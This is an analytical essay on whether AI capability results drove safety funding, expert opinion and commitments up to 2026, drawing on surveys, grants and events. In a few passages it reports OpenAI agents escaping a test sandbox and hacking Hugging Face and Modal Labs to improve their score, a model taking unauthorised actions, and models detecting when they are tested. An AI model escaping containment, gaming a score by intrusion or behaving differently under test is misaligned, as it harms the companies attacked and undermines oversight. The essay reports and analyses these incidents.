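Capability results can also increase safety funding by making people rich. Many people who own shares in AI companies were worried about AI before those shares were worth much. When an impressive new model raises the value of their shares, they can give more to a cause they already supported.

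In a September 2026 interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger cited an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners spent 10% of that each year, it would come to about $40 billion, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends annually. Berger pointed out that this was still less than 10% of American philanthropy.

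Both assumptions are doubtful. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* predicts that the new donors will give as earlier rich people did, closer to the minimum, which for an American private foundation is roughly 5% of its assets a year. Giving at that rate would halve the projection to about $18 billion. The value of the assets also depends on share prices. Fortune (2026) cites a somewhat lower estimate of $300 billion in new wealth flowing into philanthropy over several years.

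Part of the wealth now exists, at least on paper. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The company has pledged 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, were discussing which charities do the most good when they shared a car as doctoral students, so their interest in giving came before their money. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the Anthropic and OpenAI listings to create the largest charitable organisations in the world.

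Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Coefficient Giving also supports global health and farm animal welfare, and AI workers have given generously to farm animal causes. Fortune describes a campaign against factory farming in which one donor offered to match $250,000 of gifts. Other donors claimed the whole match in less than two days, and the campaign went on to raise $2.3 million. Berger said he had basically no idea how much would come through his organisation, because Anthropic's donors are a bunch of individuals.

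Read strictly, the definition counts a grant as a wake-up effect if the donor could afford it only because of an AI result. It seems better to separate such grants from those made because a result alarmed the donor. Money from someone alarmed by GPT-4 is evidence that results change minds, while money from an Anthropic founder who was already alarmed in 2016 is evidence that AI companies are valuable. From 2026 onwards, a rising total of safety grants will include both kinds, and the donor's history will be a better guide than the grant's date to which kind it is.

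### The conflict of interest

The money for scrutinising AI companies increasingly comes from people whose wealth depends on those companies. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyse the Hugging Face hack. One was Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their users. Coefficient Giving had given Redwood $36 million in November 2025, and has since recommended more than $70 million over two years. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of the leading companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If their shares crash, the money for scrutinising them disappears too. Safety groups have already lost funding this way once, when cryptocurrency crashed.

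Critics also worry about bias. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and is an observer on Anthropic's board. An Anthropic researcher also advises SaferAI on its projects, including how it rates companies. The article compares this to a drug company's early investor paying for the institute that evaluates the drug. The parties would have to disclose such ties in medicine, but no regulator requires this in AI safety. The article acknowledges that SaferAI has downgraded companies three times, so its ratings are not simply friendly, but objects to the arrangement whatever the ratings are.

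A further complication is that Redwood was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic executives and asked Berger about the impression that it was the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger replied that it definitely wasn't. He said Coefficient Giving had no personal stake in the hostility between the two companies' chief executives and shared notes with the OpenAI Foundation, which funds some of the same work. He also argued that someone has to pay for this expertise, because governments move slowly, their AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and companies should not be left to regulate themselves. He said work like Redwood's clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

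Berger's reply is fairly convincing about the past, since most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given came from the Facebook fortune. It will become less convincing if Anthropic's staff become major donors. In 2025 Coefficient Giving already directed over $200 million from donors other than its main partner, more than double the year before. Two of the three friends whose judgement Karnofsky relied on in 2016, Amodei and Olah, later co-founded Anthropic. That doesn't make their advice wrong, and Anthropic did not exist in 2016. But a critic can reasonably say that the people who assess the danger, pay for work on it and build the systems have never been fully separate groups.

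### Did the money create the attention?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, thinks wealthy donors produced much of the concern about AI. She has mapped hundreds of groups that call for strict regulation or a moratorium, and traces much of their money to a small circle of effective altruist donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. According to Fortune (2025), she put their spending at more than $1 billion, and David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. In October 2026 she published a new map with a total of $2.879 billion.

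If she is right, ChatGPT may have done little to cause a rise in safety work after its release. The donors would have paid for research, fellowships and open letters anyway, and the release was a good occasion to publicise what they had been saying for years.

Coefficient Giving's history supports much of this. In its 2025 letter, it claims to have "jumpstarted" the field from 2015 onwards, seven years before ChatGPT. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS. Musk's 2015 gift followed an open letter and a conference. Donors had already paid for much of the safety research that Bengio and others found when they started looking for it in 2023.

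The new total is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because it adds money that donors have already spent to sums that are only projected. Money promised for 2027 can't have caused anyone's alarm in 2023. The same goes for much of what donors have already given. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments for 2024 to 2026 come to about $1.5 billion, of which two-thirds falls in 2026. To test her account, one would need to add up only what donors had spent on advocacy before each rise in concern, and leave out technical research, which persuades few members of the public of anything. (Donors have since begun spending on persuasion more openly, including in the 2026 elections, as Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported.)

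Her account also explains organisations better than it explains individuals. Donors can create a fellowship, but it's harder to see how they made Hinton react as he did when a model inside Google explained a joke, or why most recent safety papers have no detectable connection to the organisations and funders on the tracker's list. Most likely, early donors built a small field because of arguments and a general trend, and the results later brought it people and money that the donors could not have attracted by themselves.

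### Who is still short of money

According to the May 2026 recruitment post, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over several years, but hardly anyone is available to investigate the grants. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

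One commenter, who has sometimes chosen grants for another safety fund, found this puzzling. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million immediately: METR, MATS, the testing groups Apollo and Palisade, and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. The grantmaker replied that some groups wanted money from other sources to avoid depending on one funder, and that such money was scarcer. Other groups, the grantmaker said, could use more money but less effectively than the alternatives, or were waiting for someone to assess them. METR had raised plenty by mid-August.

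Small and unsolicited projects seem to have a harder time getting funding. Coefficient Giving closed one of its calls for proposals so that its staff could recruit founders for its own project ideas. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that a long-running fund, which gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, warned of possible delays in 2026. However, a training organisation had started making fast grants to similar applicants. A researcher who was alarmed by the Riemann proof and wanted six months' pay to try something could therefore struggle to get it, even though the largest funder was committing over $1 billion that year.

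## Surveys and experiments on whether results change expert opinion

Papers, staff lists and grants show what people did, but seldom what they believed. Learning that requires asking them, including those who did not change what they were doing. The longest-running survey of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

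### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at leading machine learning venues. It mainly asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents also assign probabilities, totaling 100%, to the possible long-run effects of such machines on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They then say whether society should prioritize AI safety research more or less than it does now.

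| Survey | Researchers contacted | Replies | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Want more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (22%) | 2061 | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 5% | 70% |

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the 2023 figures and the expected dates for all three rounds. Most of the rest come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*

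The expected date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, despite the release of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and then by 13 years in about fourteen months. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) ran from June to August 2022, and the next survey ran in October 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, but so did the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk.

The 2047 date is shaky because it depends on how the question was asked and how the answers were analysed. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents to name years and the other half to name probabilities. Those who named years put an even chance 17 years away, while those who named probabilities put it 34 years away. Asking about automating all occupations instead of all tasks moved the date to 2116, though the two questions seem to describe nearly the same thing. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse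 survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that reducing the answers to one date requires judgement calls about how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

The change in the forecast date is more trustworthy than the date itself. Even 34 years is less than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, and the expected date for automating all occupations moved 48 years earlier. Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, researchers expected 21 sooner than before and 11 later, with an average shift of one year. Many of these tasks already seemed close in 2022, so their dates had less room to move. Still, the events of that year apparently changed researchers' general view of where AI was heading more than their view of any particular skill.

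(Some of the task forecasts have since failed badly. In 2023 the respondents thought AI would need 27 years to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI solved one in less than three.)

Researchers in 2023 expected powerful AI sooner, but they did not think it was more dangerous. In both years, Grace and colleagues asked two questions specifically about human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the median answers stayed at 5% and 10%. On the more general question in the table, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

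Support for safety research also hardly changed when timelines shortened. It had already risen by 20 points over the previous six years, when the expected date barely moved and ChatGPT did not exist. This counts against the idea that AI results persuade people to support safety research by shortening their timelines. The earlier rise fits other explanations better, such as the field's growing respectability and the arrival of models worth studying.

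The flat 70% could still hide some change in opinion. AI Impacts asks whether safety research should have more priority than it currently has. Governments had begun to pay for safety work by October 2023, so a researcher who answered "more" in both years may have wanted a much larger effort the second time. The survey would also miss a change of mind among a small group of researchers. About 1,300 people answered this question in 2023, which gives a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points. Safety's share of papers at the big conferences rose by 2.6 points the following year, so every author behind that increase could have changed their mind without a noticeable change in the survey result.

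*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey of 296 researchers. Those newly contacted expected human-level AI by 2060, similar to respondents in other surveys before ChatGPT, but the median estimated chance of an extremely bad outcome was only 2%. AI Impacts points out that the 2019 team changed many of the questions, so the apparent dip in concern relative to 2016 and 2022 may reflect those changes.

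AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the answers from the 2024 round in its full title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The expected date for advanced AI had presumably moved earlier again.

By late 2026, opinion about the pace of AI seems to have shifted. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, only 35% of the AI Impacts respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, while 38% said faster progress would. Some of the gap could be due to the different questions, since a person could want to slow the leading companies without wanting to slow the whole field. Researchers in autumn 2026 could also have been reacting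 to the hack of Hugging Face as well as to the mathematical results.

### Asking the same people again

AI Impacts surveys a new sample of researchers in each round, so the average forecast can change without anyone changing their mind. If researchers who expected AI to arrive late stopped publishing and others who expected it sooner took their place, the predicted date would become earlier.

Newcomers attracted by ChatGPT are unlikely to explain the shift, because the 2023 survey went to people who had published in 2022, and nearly all of them must have been doing AI research before ChatGPT came out. Grace and colleagues added four publication venues in 2023, but respondents from the original two conferences answered much like the rest. A change in who chose to reply is harder to rule out, because 85% of those contacted did not. The team kept its invitations vague, offered $50 for taking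 part, and found no sign of a large bias.

A panel, in which researchers question the same people repeatedly, avoids most of these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel that began in 2025. The institute recruited 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and about 1,400 members of the public.

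The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares predictions of how much AI will matter by 2040, made in summer 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The predictions used a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose by only 0.07.

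Those are small changes for nine months of rapid progress. About 15% of the experts and superforecasters raised their forecast by more than a point, and 11% lowered theirs by as much. Some of this is probably noise, since people rarely give the same answer twice. The other 74% stayed within a point of their original forecast, but some of them may still have changed their views substantially, because one point on the scale is the difference between electricity and agriculture.

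The scale also can't show whether anyone became more alarmed, because a technology at level 10 could be wonderful or terrible. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a later wave, in which panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. If the institute asks them again after the mathematical results of autumn 2026, the change in their answers will come much closer to measuring a wake-up effect on beliefs.

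One forecast in the spring survey already looked too low before the survey closed. METR measures the length of software tasks that an AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the progress that the experts had expected over eight months had happened in less than three weeks.

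That had no time to affect their other answers. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and put the likely date at 2050 if that happened. This is slightly later than the AI Impacts date from 2023, even though the institute's definition leaves out physical work and so should be easier to meet. But the panel includes economists and policy specialists, and the question is about what a majority of panelists will accept. The institute revised its account of an earlier question of that type after readers objected to it. The survey closed nine days before OpenAI announced the Erdős result, so all of the year's most famous mathematics came later.

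The institute also ran an earlier tournament, in 2022, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters predicted threats to humanity's survival. It published the first accuracy scores in September 2025. The panel is more useful here because the scores show which forecasters were wrong but not what they concluded from their errors.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, largely junior AI professionals, who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040 and feared the consequences. Their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly right. A new result is least likely to have a wake-up effect on people who already share the safety community's expectations, because it only confirms what they had planned for.

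### Experiments

Randomised experiments avoid the confounders that affect these surveys. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports one on AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS papers, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", then read one of four randomly assigned passages and rated the statements again.

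Three of the passages were warnings. Stuart Russell explained the alignment problem, the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote mainly about the dangers of other technologies, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth, the comparison passage, was a *Wired* article about preventing the misuse of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

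The experts became slightly more concerned after reading, but no passage had a statistically significant effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. From the start, 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so few were left to persuade of that. Field suspects that experts hold settled worldviews, in which AI is either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent, and that a short passage can't change them. That may be true, and it would fit LeCun's disagreement with Hinton, but the small sample explains the finding just as well.

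Field also tested arguments rather than AI results. Aschenbrenner's passage is the closest to a result because its argument is based on how fast AI has improved. Several respondents rejected that sort of reasoning. One complained of naive extrapolation from a graph and said they would be a very rich investor if trends predicted the future.

Studies of the public have also mostly used arguments and articles. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants gave their views before and after reading a packet that described an AI system in either human or mechanical terms. The researchers added a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe risks to check that a single reading session could shift opinions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. The survey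 had no comparison group, and people who choose to attend a talk on this subject may be unusually ready to change their minds.

None of these studies randomly assigned researchers, officials or funders to see a new AI capability. This would be hard to do with a famous result, because specialists hear about it within hours, leaving no uninformed group for comparison. A company could do it with an unreleased model by showing the model to a random half of a group of outside researchers, then asking the whole group a year later what they were working on.

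The public is a poor substitute for these groups, and studying it could overestimate or underestimate how much results affect them. ChatGPT astonished the public much more than specialists, so an experiment on the public would have exaggerated its effect on researchers. In the forecasting panel, however, the public's forecasts moved only about a third as far as the experts'. Superforecasters may be a better model for professional grantmakers, who also weigh evidence about many subjects, although a grantmaker decides where millions of dollars go and a superforecaster risks only a bad score.

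### Why belief often doesn't lead to safety work

Someone who decides that powerful AI is near may join a safety team, join a company that is building it, or continue their existing research. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 54% of respondents called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. 70% wanted society to give safety research more priority, but only about 4% of papers at the big conferences the next year were about safety. A researcher can want more safety research while hoping that others will do it.

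Many people who build the most capable AI systems are worried about them but work on them anyway. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth, so people closer to the technology seem to expect more from it.

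*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, shows the same thing on a larger scale. In it, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines. Stephanie Chan, who signed it, wrote that after a decade in AI she had been "surprised again and again" by how fast it advanced, however often she updated her predictions. Her account is direct testimony that capability progress can move a person to sign a public statement. But signing is a small commitment compared with changing jobs, and the signatories might not slow down by themselves because, according to the statement, competition pushes every company and country to keep going.

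Shorter timelines can also make capability work more attractive for good reasons, since anyone who believes rapid progress could bring large benefits has a reason to build AI faster. In the spring 2026 panel, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. The forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* suggest that rapid progress could raise life expectancy by ten years and prevent more than a million deaths from diseases that cannot currently be eradicated.

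Other researchers are sympathetic to safety work but don't take it up. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* looks for reasons in several older surveys. In the 2022 AI Impacts data, the researchers most sympathetic to alignment had at most five years' experience, had attended university in North America, or had already thought a lot about high-level machine intelligence. The link with experience may help to explain the shortage of senior supervisors. If an AI result mostly persuades early-career researchers, more people will need mentors but few of them will be able to mentor others. The link with prior thought is harder to interpret, since people who are worried about a subject also tend to think about it more.

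Vael Gates interviewed close to 100 researchers around 2022, and only 39% had heard of AI alignment. Some said they would work on it or had already tried. Others felt unqualified or thought there was too little literature to build on. Awareness has probably grown since then. In Field's sample, two-thirds knew at least a little about the alignment problem, though that sample included some safety researchers. The many safety papers published since 2024 should also have given newcomers more to build on.

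In early 2021, AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people into the field, ran a survey asking respondents what would help them. Academics mostly wanted reading lists, overviews of the field and project ideas. People in industry were more concerned about funding and more interested in jobs, internships and fellowships. About half of the respondents probably came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, so they were already interested and mostly lacked a practical way in. The survey's organiser recalled that between 20% and 70% of respondents had asked for help that was already available but that they did not know about.

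## Whether attention became lasting commitment

Yudkowsky expected most people who promise to act on AI risk to keep postponing. Surveys don't test this, because they record only what people think at the time. But interest in the subject has surged twice, in 2023 and in 2026, and both times some of the people and companies involved made promises specific enough to check.

### The promises of 2023

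The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories wanted a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, which explicitly links the letter to a capability result. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to *Where Did All the AI Doomers Go?*. No leading company paused, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

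The Statement on AI Risk followed on 30 May. Its single sentence ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis among the signatories. Krueger says he initiated the statement, while the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* credits the center with writing it. Both could be true if he proposed it and the center drafted it.

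Signing the statement did not commit anyone to do anything. The head of an AI company could sign it and then speed up AI development without breaking a promise, which may be why several were willing to sign. The statement changed what respectable people could say in public, but we can't learn from it whether commitments last.

OpenAI made a much more expensive promise in July 2023, when it founded its Superalignment team. The team was to work out how to control a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. OpenAI said it had no solution to this problem, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. (The words "so far" matter. OpenAI has bought a great many more chips since, so even a fully honoured pledge would have been a shrinking share of its total.)

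About half a dozen people familiar with the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the computing power it had been promised. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months into its planned four years.

Leike and Sutskever kept working on AI safety after their team ended. Leike went to Anthropic to do similar work. Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, and in July 2026 he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by AI company employees. Both were interested in alignment before ChatGPT, and Leike had already worked on it for years. The surge of 2023 brought them a promise of a large budget, but they didn't receive it.

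### How far interest ebbed

By 2025 several writers said the alarm of 2023 had passed. The Atlantic's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) recalls that ChatGPT almost immediately moved the fear of an AI takeover from films into serious public discussion, but says the panic then settled and technology executives moved on. *Where Did All the AI Doomers Go?* says the alarm has grown much quieter. Neither writer measured the change, so these accounts are impressions.

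Governments changed their vocabulary too. Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit, and India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that included testing requirements for the most powerful AI models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

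Techdirt's *2024*, a critic's history of what it calls the AI panic, attributes the change to a backlash. It says campaigners gained influence over Congress and the European Union in 2023 but took their warnings too far, which turned people against them in 2024. If so, the decline was partly a reaction to advocacy, and might have been milder if people had been responding only to the AI results.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which many users found a smaller improvement than they had been led to expect. If impressive results make people worry by shortening their timelines, a disappointing one should make them worry less, and in public discussion it seems to have done so. MIT Technology Review interviewed worried experts as part of a package on correcting AI hype. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduced the interviews by calling it a weird time to be an AI doomer. But Hinton, Bengio,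 Stuart Russell and the others were still worried. They had already committed themselves, and one disappointing product gave them little reason to stop.

Work on AI safety grew even as discussion of it declined. Safety's share of papers at the big conferences rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 6.1% in 2025, and Coefficient Giving's technical grants more than tripled in 2025. Some of this growth was probably a delayed result of the attention in 2023. Commitments were growing faster than ever in August 2025, even though the headlines at the time gave the impression that the attention had failed to produce them.

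The clearest example of an institution that lasted is the British institute, which the government set up in 2023. It was still testing new models in the summer of 2026. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests that summer. METR and Redwood Research, which companies called in to investigate that summer's incidents, were also doing well, but both began before ChatGPT, so the surge didn't create them.

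### Whether the field was ready

People in AI safety sometimes argue that the field was unprepared for the interest ChatGPT brought. The public, and then legislators, wanted to know what to do, but advocates had spent years arguing that there was a problem and much less time working out practical answers. On this view, much of the attention was wasted because the field had nothing ready for interested people to act on.

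Anthropic's chief executive makes a related criticism of the pause letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

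He is a little unfair to the letter, which proposed that laboratories and outside experts use the six months to write shared safety rules. He also runs a company that would have had to stop. The growth in papers shows that many researchers found useful things to study in the models of 2023. But McAleese's low staff count for 2022 and Coefficient Giving's slow start on grants in 2024 suggest the field was not ready.

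The British government went from announcing a taskforce to running an institute in about seven months, with help from people like Krueger who already knew the subject. So the AI safety field had enough people to staff one new body quickly, but it could not have absorbed everyone who became interested. To do that, it would have needed more senior researchers and grantmakers before November 2022, when few people outside the field saw any reason to pay for them. Even with better preparation, interest might have faded, because no catastrophe followed the warnings and people got used to chatbots.

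### The order of events in 2026

In 2023 the impressive results came first and the warnings followed. The order in 2026 was messier.

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals that its Mythos model can find and exploit hidden software flaws | Capability result |
| 20 May | OpenAI announces the Erdős result | Capability result |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a mechanism that could pause AI development worldwide | Advocacy |
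| 11 July | "Stop the AI Race" protesters march in San Francisco | Advocacy |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked Hugging Face | Incident |
| By 30 July | Over 1,000 AI company employees sign *Pacing the Frontier* | Advocacy |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic; OpenAI announces its Navier-Stokes solution | Resignation; capability result |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress | Advocacy |
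| 20 November | An Anthropic mathematician announces the Riemann proof | Capability result |
| 30 November | Anthropic says it has delayed training its next model | Company decision |

The march that Huo mentions and Anthropic's call for a pause mechanism both came before 21 July, so neither can have been a response to the news about Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic explained its call by pointing to a trend. Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and AI might soon be able to build its own successors without much human oversight.

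Mythos is the best candidate in 2026 for a capability result with a wake-up effect. It found flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software, and Axios reports that this prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. That June the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April. But Mythos is an unusual capability result because what it could do was itself dangerous, so people didn't have to infer a distant threat from something like a game of Go.

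The hack prompted faster action than any AI result had. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to improve their score. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic, which had found incidents of its own, paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Both companies added systems to watch for this kind of behaviour. Competing companies had shown no sign of taking such steps after GPT-4.

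The cause of *Pacing the Frontier* is less clear. Nolan reports that the rogue agents prompted it, but the statement doesn't mention them. Its stated reason is that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It appeared at most nine days after OpenAI disclosed the hack, a short time to agree on a text and collect over a thousand signatures at rival companies. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Most likely, people were already concerned, as Anthropic's appeal in June suggests, and the hack prompted them to sign. The statement has since reached 1,386 signatures.

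### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on X on 8 September. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By the next day, the post had more than 115 million views, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

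He told Mills that his breaking point was the pressure to win at a time when models were improving faster and becoming harder to monitor. Models now routinely detect when someone is testing them. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said, though he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He also thought the recent hacking incidents had made the danger evident. OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes solution on the same day, but he did not cite mathematics as a reason and had presumably made up his mind before the announcement.

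Capability progress was therefore part of Coxon's explanation, as it was of Benton's when he left Anthropic's safety team for METR, though neither pointed to a single result. Coxon's decision is a better sign of conviction than a signature because it was costly. He had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six, although he still has shares in OpenAI.

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that Hinton's warning in 2023 and the departures of Sutskever and Leike in 2024 did not spread the way Coxon's post did. Timing may explain much of the difference. Coxon resigned seven weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure, so his readers had a recent example of what worried him. A nearly identical post in the autumn of 2025, when people were discussing whether AI was a bubble, might have been forgotten within a day.

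### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon's post, but he gives two other reasons for publishing it. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatically devoted collective. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

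According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly supported him by that evening. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had come out against slowing down.

Critics noticed that a slowdown would benefit the leading company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. Karpf was willing to believe the concern was genuine but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. The hack may still have frightened Amodei, but his commercial interest makes the essay weaker evidence of his state of mind than it would be from someone with nothing to sell.

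The year's mathematical results had surprisingly little to do with these decisions. The clearest example of someone changing their views because of them is Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder. In October he cited AI's progress on creative-seeming mathematics, along with a benchmark of research ability, as reasons to think AI could improve itself without human help in 2027 rather than 2028. This changed his view of the timing, but he was already worried enough in 2021 to help found a company devoted to AI safety.

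On this evidence, a capability result set off much of the government's and Anthropic's response in the spring, and an incident set off most of the visible response after 21 July. A gradual increase in how much AI contributed to AI research was behind both. The people closest to it cite this increase often, and no single demonstration captures it. Capability results and incidents also overlap as causes, because an agent must be capable to escape from a test environment, and the hack was alarming partly because it was skilful. So 2023 remains the cleaner test of what impressive results can do by themselves.

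### Money in the 2026 elections

Political donors had taken sides on AI regulation well before the hack. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a body that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections), launched in 2025 to discourage such regulation. It had more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

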